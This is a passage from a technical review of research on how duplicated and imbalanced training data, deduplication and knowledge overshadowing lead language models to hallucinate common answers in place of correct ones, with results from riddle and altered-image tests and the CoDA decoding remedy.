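Extra passes never raise the loss in this formula, however, so it cannot represent actual harm. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds a penalty for repetition that grows faster than the number of repeats and is steeper for larger models and smaller corpora. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on documents drawn repeatedly from limited pools. The smaller models lost little, but the larger ones fell increasingly behind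 models trained on fresh text. A developer who tests a corpus only on small models could therefore underestimate the harm to a large one.

Some repetition is necessary, since models need many exposures to store a fact reliably. Miao and Kearns argue against removing all duplicates for this reason, and their experiments are the main ones to measure how extra copies affect hallucination itself. In their simplest models, giving extra weight to 312 of 5,000 training statements halved hallucination in some cases. The benefit disappeared when they gave all 5,000 the same extra weight, because this restored the original relative frequencies. All the statements were true, so the experiment shows only that repeating correct facts can help.

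### Copies and restatements

Repeating a fact in the same words affects a model differently from rewording it. Chang, Park and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on invented passages, each presented ten times, either in identical copies or in ten different wordings. The identical copies at first caused a larger increase in the probability the model assigned to the passages' details, but the model forgot those details faster. By the end of the experiment, the two methods had produced about the same gain. With the varied wordings, the model predicted the details almost as well in a new sentence as in the original one.

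The difference was much larger for Allen-Zhu and Li, whose models could answer almost no questions about biographies they had seen in only one wording, even after fine-tuning. OLMo may have coped better with identical copies because it had already learned from hundreds of billions of tokens of ordinary text. The studies also used different tests, which matters because a detail can become more probable without becoming the model's answer.

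If the same holds for falsehoods, thousands of identical copies of a false claim would mainly lead a model to recite it when the prompt resembles the source. The same claim in thousands of wordings would be more likely to affect answers to many different questions. Neither experiment tested this on real misinformation.

Many duplicates fall between these extremes. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) trained a model on passages that differed in a few tokens and measured how well its exposure to the original could be detected, with a score of 0.5 equivalent to guessing.

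| Versions of a passage in training | Detection score |
|---|---|
| One copy | 0.59 |
| Ten identical copies | 0.90 |
| Ten versions with 4 tokens replaced | 0.87 |
| Ten versions with about a third of tokens replaced | 0.68 |

A model can thus memorize a passage by combining overlapping fragments. If the replacements are evenly spaced, the versions share no run of 50 tokens, so a search for identical runs of that length misses them.

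When fine-tuning data contains many duplicates, counting the copies of each example is a good way to predict which examples a model will memorise. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) reports that duplicate counts scored 0.96 on WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's loss on each example scored only 0.79.

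### What deduplication removes and misses

Deduplication removes text that shares long runs of words, such as adverts, legal notices and reposted articles. Most of the evidence for it concerns recitation, which it reduces effectively. But Lee and colleagues point out that the words crediting a source often recur across documents, so deduplication might also remove a statement's attribution.

Deduplication that matches wording misses claims that have been reworded. "Break a mirror and you will have seven years of bad luck" and "Seven years of misfortune follow anyone who breaks a mirror" share no run of five words, so their Jaccard index, calculated on such runs, is zero. The search for identical runs of at least 50 tokens would miss them too. It would also miss a shorter claim copied word for word, unless enough of the surrounding text matched.

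Such restatements may act more like copies as models improve. Kazdan and colleagues compared the gradients that documents and their translations produce, which show how training on each would change a model. In weak models, the gradients depended mostly on surface features such as language. In more capable models, a document and its translation pushed the parameters in more similar directions than unrelated documents did. If $n$ documents express $K$ equally common meanings, the researchers estimate that they are worth only

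$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + \rho\,(n-1)/K}$$

independent documents, where $\rho$ measures how similar the gradients are for different wordings of one meaning. With a million documents and 100,000 meanings, a model with a $\rho$ of 0.1 gets the equivalent of 500,000 independent documents, and a model with a $\rho$ of 0.5 only about 167,000. This part is still theory, because the researchers could not train models large enough to test it and used exact copies instead.

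They also searched about 190 million already deduplicated web documents. In samples of more than 10 million, each document's closest neighbour was typically much nearer in meaning than the trend in smaller samples predicted. In a corpus of model-written text, this began at about a tenth of that sample size. A developer could try to delete these similar documents too, but would lose many of the restatements that help a model recall facts.

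Deduplication also removes repeated text regardless of whether it is true, so it can make a false claim relatively more common. Suppose ninety sites carry the same agency report with the correct death toll from a flood, and ten people each write their own post giving a wrong figure. Deduplication leaves one correct document and ten wrong ones, raising the false share from 10 to 91 per cent. If the agency had made the mistake and the ten people had corrected it, the false share would fall from 90 to 9 per cent.

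Developers can restore some of the balance by repeating chosen sources after deduplication. *K2-V2* (2025) describes this for an open language model. Its developers removed about 17 per cent of their documents as exact duplicates, then removed near-copies across 99 Common Crawl snapshots and other sources. Removing these accidental copies let them choose which documents the model would see more than once.

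## Common patterns that displace the right answer

When asked for a famous singer in North Korea, a language model answered Kim Jong Un, who is a politician. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this knowledge overshadowing, in which a more common fact displaces a less common one that shares its wording. This can happen even if no training document calls Kim a singer. Texts about famous people in North Korea presumably mention its leader far more often than its singers, and the word "singer" in the question had too little effect to rule him out.

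A more common fact can displace the right answer even when every statement in the training data is true, up to date and unduplicated. Displacement depends on how far the common fact outnumbers the other, so the displaced fact need not be especially rare.

To define the effect, Zhang and colleagues compare two groups of training statements that share some wording, $X$. Statements in the larger group add the wording $a$ and have the answer $Y_a$. Those in the smaller group add $b$ and have the answer $Y_b$. In the example, $X$ is "A famous … in North Korea is", $b$ is "singer", and $a$ could be "politician". Overshadowing occurs when the prompt contains $X$ and $b$ but the model answers $Y_a$. The measure is the relative hallucination rate:

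$$R = \frac{\text{HR}}{\text{RR}} = \frac{p(Y_a \mid X, b)}{p(Y_a \mid X, a)}$$

HR is how often the model wrongly gives the common answer, RR is how often it gives that answer where it is correct, and $R$ is HR divided by RR. If a model names Kim in 90 per cent of answers about politicians, where Kim is correct, and in 45 per cent of answers about singers, where Kim is wrong, $R$ is 50 per cent. When $R$ is 100 per cent, the model names Kim equally often for politicians and singers.

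### The log-linear law

Zhang and colleagues found that $R$ rises in a straight line with the logarithm of three quantities:

$$R(P) = \alpha \log\frac{P}{P_c} \qquad R(L) = \beta \log\frac{L}{L_c} \qquad R(S) = \gamma \log\frac{S}{S_c}$$

- $P$ is the number of common statements divided by the number of less common ones.
- $L$ is the length of the shared wording plus the distinguishing wording, divided by the length of the distinguishing wording. With six shared words and the single word "singer", it is 7.
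- $S$ is the size of the model.

The other symbols are constants fitted to the results. Each doubling of $P$ adds the same amount to $R$, so going from 50:1 to 100:1 raises $R$ as much as going from 5:1 to 10:1. The law can hold only over a limited range, since the rate cannot exceed 100 per cent.

In one example, a longer prompt led GPT-4o to the wrong answer. When the prompt briefly described putting a dead cat in Schrödinger's box, the model correctly gave the cat no chance of being alive. When the prompt listed the contents of the box at length, the model answered 50 per cent, which is the answer to the original thought experiment, where the cat starts out alive.

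Zhang and colleagues trained models on sequences of random tokens because nobody can count every way a real corpus states a fact. They set $P$ at six values from 2:1 to 100:1, with 100 sets of statements for each, and held the other quantities constant. The models had 160 million to 13 billion parameters. They describe the models as trained from scratch, although they mention fine-tuning Llama 2 on the synthetic data in their appendix. The fitted lines also predicted the results of fine-tuning models on invented facts in ordinary language, with an average error of 8 per cent of the actual rate.

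An earlier paper, *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), gives the measured rates in more detail. The researchers fine-tuned models on random sequences and on questions about invented facts. The table shows $R$ for some of them.

| Training data | Model | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | Pythia, 160 million parameters | 46.6% | 74.2% | 92.6% | 95.8% |
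| Random tokens | Pythia, 2.8 billion | 63.4% | 85.1% | 87.0% | 92.7% |
| Random tokens | Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.5% | 86.2% | 96.3% | 100.0% |
| Dates of events | Pythia, 410 million | 16.5% | 19.4% | 21.6% | 26.3% |
| Dates of events | Llama 2, 7 billion | 45.7% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 70.5% |
| Questions with "not" | Llama 2, 7 billion | 72.7% | 76.8% | 81.5% | 83.0% |

The last row covers pairs such as "who is a renowned physicist" and "who is not a renowned physicist", where the model often gave the same name for both.

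The training loss suggests why imbalance has this effect. Suppose a model ignores the distinguishing word and gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the statements. At a ratio of $P$ to 1, its average loss on the answer is

$$\frac{P}{P+1}\ln\frac{P+1}{P} + \frac{1}{P+1}\ln(P+1)$$

This loss is 0.69 at 1:1, 0.30 at 10:1 and 0.06 at 100:1. A model that used the word perfectly would have a loss of zero, so these figures are the most that learning to use the word can reduce the loss, and that maximum shrinks as the data becomes more lopsided. Zhang and colleagues instead offer a mathematical bound showing that models should learn a pattern better when it has more examples and longer shared wording. The bound doesn't directly cover how often a model will apply the pattern where it doesn't belong.

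The evidence from a real corpus is thinner, since it consists of five chosen examples that illustrate the effect without showing how often it occurs. Zhang and colleagues gave five requests to OLMo, whose training data is public, and counted mentions of the competing descriptions. When they asked for outstanding male nurses, the answers included a woman and a soccer player. The more common description had 112,177 mentions, compared with 5,124 for the requested one.

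### Whether larger models are more prone to it

Zhang and colleagues conclude from their law that overshadowing increases with model size. They suggest that larger models compress their training data more efficiently and, in doing so, merge less common facts into common patterns.

Their own earlier figures support this only in part. On random tokens, the largest Pythia model had a higher rate than the smallest at 10:1, but a lower one at 50:1 and 100:1. Averaged over the four ratios, the rates for five sizes of Pythia ran from 77.3 to 82.1 per cent, and the four smaller models were within 1.4 points of one another. The 2025 comparison of model sizes used a ratio of 5:1, so the trend may hold only when the imbalance is mild. Comparing Pythia with Llama does not isolate the effect of size, because the families differ in other ways too. On dates of events, for instance, the 2.8-billion-parameter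 Phi-2 had higher rates than the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J at three of the four ratios.

Kandpal and colleagues found that larger models also recall more rare facts. Both findings can hold, because $R$ counts only errors in which the model gives the common answer, and a larger model can make more of these errors while making fewer errors overall. Suppose a small model answers 20 per cent of questions about less common facts correctly, gives the common answer to 30 per cent, and gives some other wrong answer to 50 per cent. A larger model might answer 50 per cent correctly, give the common answer to 40 per cent, and give some other wrong answer to 10 per cent.

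### Judging an inference by its conclusion

Common patterns can also affect whether a model accepts that one statement follows from another. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) tested LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B on pairs of statements. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" implies that he is a politician from Texas. The researchers then replaced the verb phrase in each first statement with a random one, such as "resided in", so that the second statement hardly ever followed.

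They also asked each model whether the conclusion was true on its own. The models were 1.9 to 2.2 times as likely to accept an invalid inference when they had labeled its conclusion true. The models' answers apparently depended on whether the conclusion was familiar rather than whether it followed from the premises.

Word frequency had a similar effect. Models accepted more invalid inferences when the first statement used rarer words than the conclusion. In ordinary text, this difference often indicates a valid inference, because specific words tend to be rarer than general ones and often imply them, as "sprints" implies "runs". It does not indicate validity when the statements are paired at random, but it still made the models 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to accept the inference when placeholders such as "location X" replaced the names.

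McKenna and colleagues measured how much familiarity affected scores on the original pairs. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 when familiarity pointed to the right answer and 10.8 when it pointed to the wrong one. LLaMA's score fell from 65.5 to 8.1, and PaLM's from 79.1 to 31.5. A test made up mostly of familiar truths could therefore make a model look much better at inference than it is.

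Well-known names made new inferences harder for GPT-3.5. It recognised 92.3 per cent of valid inferences with their original names, 66.5 per cent when the researchers substituted rare names, and 55.3 per cent when they substituted common ones. Frequent mentions of a person help a model recall facts about them, but may also make it harder for the model to reason about a new statement involving them.

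LLaMA and PaLM were base models, so the effect must already be present after pretraining. The evidence linking it to particular training text is less direct, because McKenna and colleagues judged familiarity from the models' own answers and took word frequencies from Google's counts of words in books.

### Familiar riddles with the trick removed

Changing one detail of a famous riddle puts the common answer in conflict with the right one. In one classic riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse's name. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) changed his departure to Monday, which needs no trick to explain. It tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 30 pairs of original and altered riddles, without letting the models reason at length first.

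The nine models answered 84.9 per cent of the real riddles correctly but only 50.7 per cent of the altered ones. All nine did worse on the altered riddles, though Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell least. In nine out of ten errors on the altered riddles, the models gave an inventive answer when a literal one was enough.

A separate test connects these errors to memorised text. When the researchers gave models the first 40 per cent of each real riddle, some reproduced up to 43 per cent of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version.

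People showed the opposite pattern, with 50.5 per cent correct on the real riddles and 80.5 per cent on the altered ones. However, the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, so these participants had no memorised solution to mislead them. The comparison therefore shows that the altered riddles are easy for newcomers, but not how people who knew the originals well would do.

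*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) found a similar drop on 149 variations of 25 well-known puzzles. Prompting the models to reason in a structured way helped but did not close the gap.

### Pictures with an extra stripe or leg

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) added a fourth stripe to the three-striped Adidas logo and asked five models that accept images, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, to count the stripes. They made similar changes to animals, flags, chess sets and game boards. The models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly, but averaged 17.05 per cent accuracy on the altered ones, where 75.7 per cent of their answers matched the familiar version.

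That average includes optical illusions, where a model could get about half right by guessing yes or no. The average for the six counting tasks alone works out at 11.4 per cent. For animals with an extra leg, it was 2.1 per cent.

The failure seems to occur after the model has seen the extra leg. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of one small model's vision encoder, the part that turns an image into numbers. The classifier told four-legged from five-legged animals with 95 per cent accuracy, so the information was available, but the complete model did not use it and scored 50 per cent, no better than chance.

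Newer models have the same problem. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 554 pairs of images, such as a normal rabbit and one with four ears. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) also tested GPT-5 on counting.

| Test | Familiar version | Altered version | People, altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riddles, nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% | 80.5% |
| Logos, animals and other images, five models from 2025 | 100% | 17.05% | varies by task |
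| Counting parts of objects, 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% | 97.5% |
| Counting, GPT-5 | 93.2% | 15.1% | no figure |

Scores from different rows are not directly comparable, partly because the 16 models chose from four possible answers. Of these models, Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the normal images, at 96.9 per cent, but fell to 47.5 per cent on the altered ones. When the models got an altered image wrong, they gave the usual number 77 per cent of the time. If they were simply bad at counting, their errors would be more varied.

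Models were more likely to overlook a missing part than an extra one. They gave the usual number for about two thirds of the images with a part removed, compared with 22 to 36 per cent of those with parts added. Replacing a word such as "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so recognising the picture seems to trigger the usual number. Warning models that an image might be altered raised average accuracy by only 4.3 points, and letting four of the models reason first raised it by 3.8.

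The results of these tests also conflict on model size. Vo and colleagues found that larger open models gave the familiar answer more often than smaller ones. In *CounterCount*, larger models usually did better on altered images, except in the Gemma 3 family. The newer results do not fit a general rule that overshadowing grows with model size.

The effect also varies with the subject. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, GPT-5 scored 85.1 per cent on altered industrial images, compared with 72.6 per cent on the originals.

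### Wrong answers despite knowing the facts

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested whether models make such errors on facts they can state correctly when asked directly. They wrote 2,925 descriptions, each of which fitted two similar scientists except for one fact that ruled out one of them. The model had to choose between the two names without searching the web. Separate questions checked whether it knew the deciding facts.

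| Model | Wrong choices, less reasoning | Wrong choices, more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 10.6% |

With less reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered both fact questions correctly for 61 per cent of the choices it got wrong. No model answered both fact questions wrongly for more than 5.5 per cent of its errors. When the researchers put the scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight settings produced no errors. The models could compare the candidates, but often failed to use the relevant fact without seeing it written down. Gemini helped to write these questions, so comparing its low error rate with the others may not be fair.

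Hu and colleagues also wrote 500 everyday questions in which the prompt contains the deciding fact. They were following up a popular example that asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. Ordinary text usually associates short distances with walking, and that association overrides the purpose of the trip. Error rates on the 500 questions ranged from 3.6 per cent for Gemini to 36.4 per cent for DeepSeek.

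Their mathematical account compares the right answer, $y^*$, with the answer that a common association suggests, $y_s$. For a prompt $z$,

$$\frac{P(y_s \mid z)}{P(y^* \mid z)} \gtrsim \frac{\pi_s}{\pi^*} \cdot \frac{P(y_s \mid z, s)}{P(y^* \mid z, *)}$$

Here $\pi_s$ and $\pi^*$ are the shares of pretraining text that contain the misleading association and the correct one. The last fraction compares how strongly each association leads to its answer. If the misleading association is more common and leads to its answer at least as strongly, the wrong answer is more likely than the correct one. But the derivation assumes that the prompt does not shift the balance between the two associations, which is close to assuming the error it is meant to explain. The formula therefore describes when common associations would displace correct ones, but does not prove that models work this way.

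A simple preference for famous names cannot explain the results. The wrong scientist was the more famous of the two in 61 per cent of the questions, yet every model made fewer errors on those questions than on the rest. Hu and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on how strongly a name is associated with a particular award, employer or field. This would fit Zhang and colleagues' definition, which is based on statements with shared wording rather than all mentions of a name. Neither explanation could be tested directly, because the models' training data is secret.

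### Subtracting the common answer

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no further training. Their method, CoDA, is a form of contrastive decoding, which chooses each word by comparing two sets of predictions:

1. The program hides one token of the prompt at a time and checks how the model's predictions change. If hiding "singer" leaves them much the same, the common pattern has probably overshadowed that word.
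2. It lists the next tokens that are reasonably probable, meaning at least 1 per cent as probable as the top choice.
3. It scores each by how much the hidden word raises its probability, and picks the highest score.

For a token that is reasonably probable with and without the hidden word, the score is

$$\text{score}(y) = \log p(y \mid X) - \log p(y \mid X')$$

where, in this formula, $X$ is the full prompt and $X'$ is the prompt without the hidden word. Suppose the full prompt gives Kim a probability of 60 per cent and a real singer 10 per cent, and hiding "singer" changes these to 80 and 1 per cent. Kim's score is $\ln(0.6/0.8) = -0.29$ and the singer's is $\ln(0.1/0.01) = 2.30$, so the program picks the singer. A separate rule covers tokens that are probable only with the full prompt.

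The published gains of 27.9, 13.1 and 18.3 per cent are percentage points over greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Each is the largest gain on its test.

| Test | Model | Greedy decoding | CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overshadowing, synthetic statements | Mistral 7B | 21.6% | 49.5% |
| MemoTrap, proverbs with a changed ending | Llama 2 7B | 28.8% | 41.9% |
| NQ-Swap, text that contradicts a known fact | Llama 2 7B | 8.5% | 26.8% |

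CoDA beat the other methods tested, including having the model reason step by step, but most answers were still wrong. It helps less as the imbalance grows. An earlier version of the method cut Llama 2's hallucination rate on synthetic data from 56.3 to 38.5 per cent when the imbalance was 10:1, but only from 96.1 to 82.6 per cent when it was 100:1. Trying each token in turn also adds computation, especially for long prompts. Repeating the overlooked condition in the prompt is simpler, but it raised the hallucination rate about as often as it lowered it.

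### Rebalancing the training data

Changing the data would address the imbalance itself, but there is little evidence on how well it works. *Beyond Perception Errors* comes closest.

*Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) reports that two small Qwen models at first got none of the altered animals in Vo and colleagues' test right. Further training on computer-drawn birds and normally four-legged animals with varying numbers of legs raised their scores to between 21.8 and 34.6 per cent. The training hardly helped with other objects, so a developer might need separate examples for each pattern.

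Zhang and colleagues doubt that general rebalancing is practical, because someone would have to list every condition that might overshadow another. Their law also implies that rebalancing would take a lot of work. On dates of events, Llama 2's rate was 70.5 per cent at 100:1 and 45.7 per cent at 10:1. To get from 100:1 to 10:1, a developer would have to write ten times as many statements of the less common fact or delete nine tenths of the common ones, and the model would still often give the common answer.
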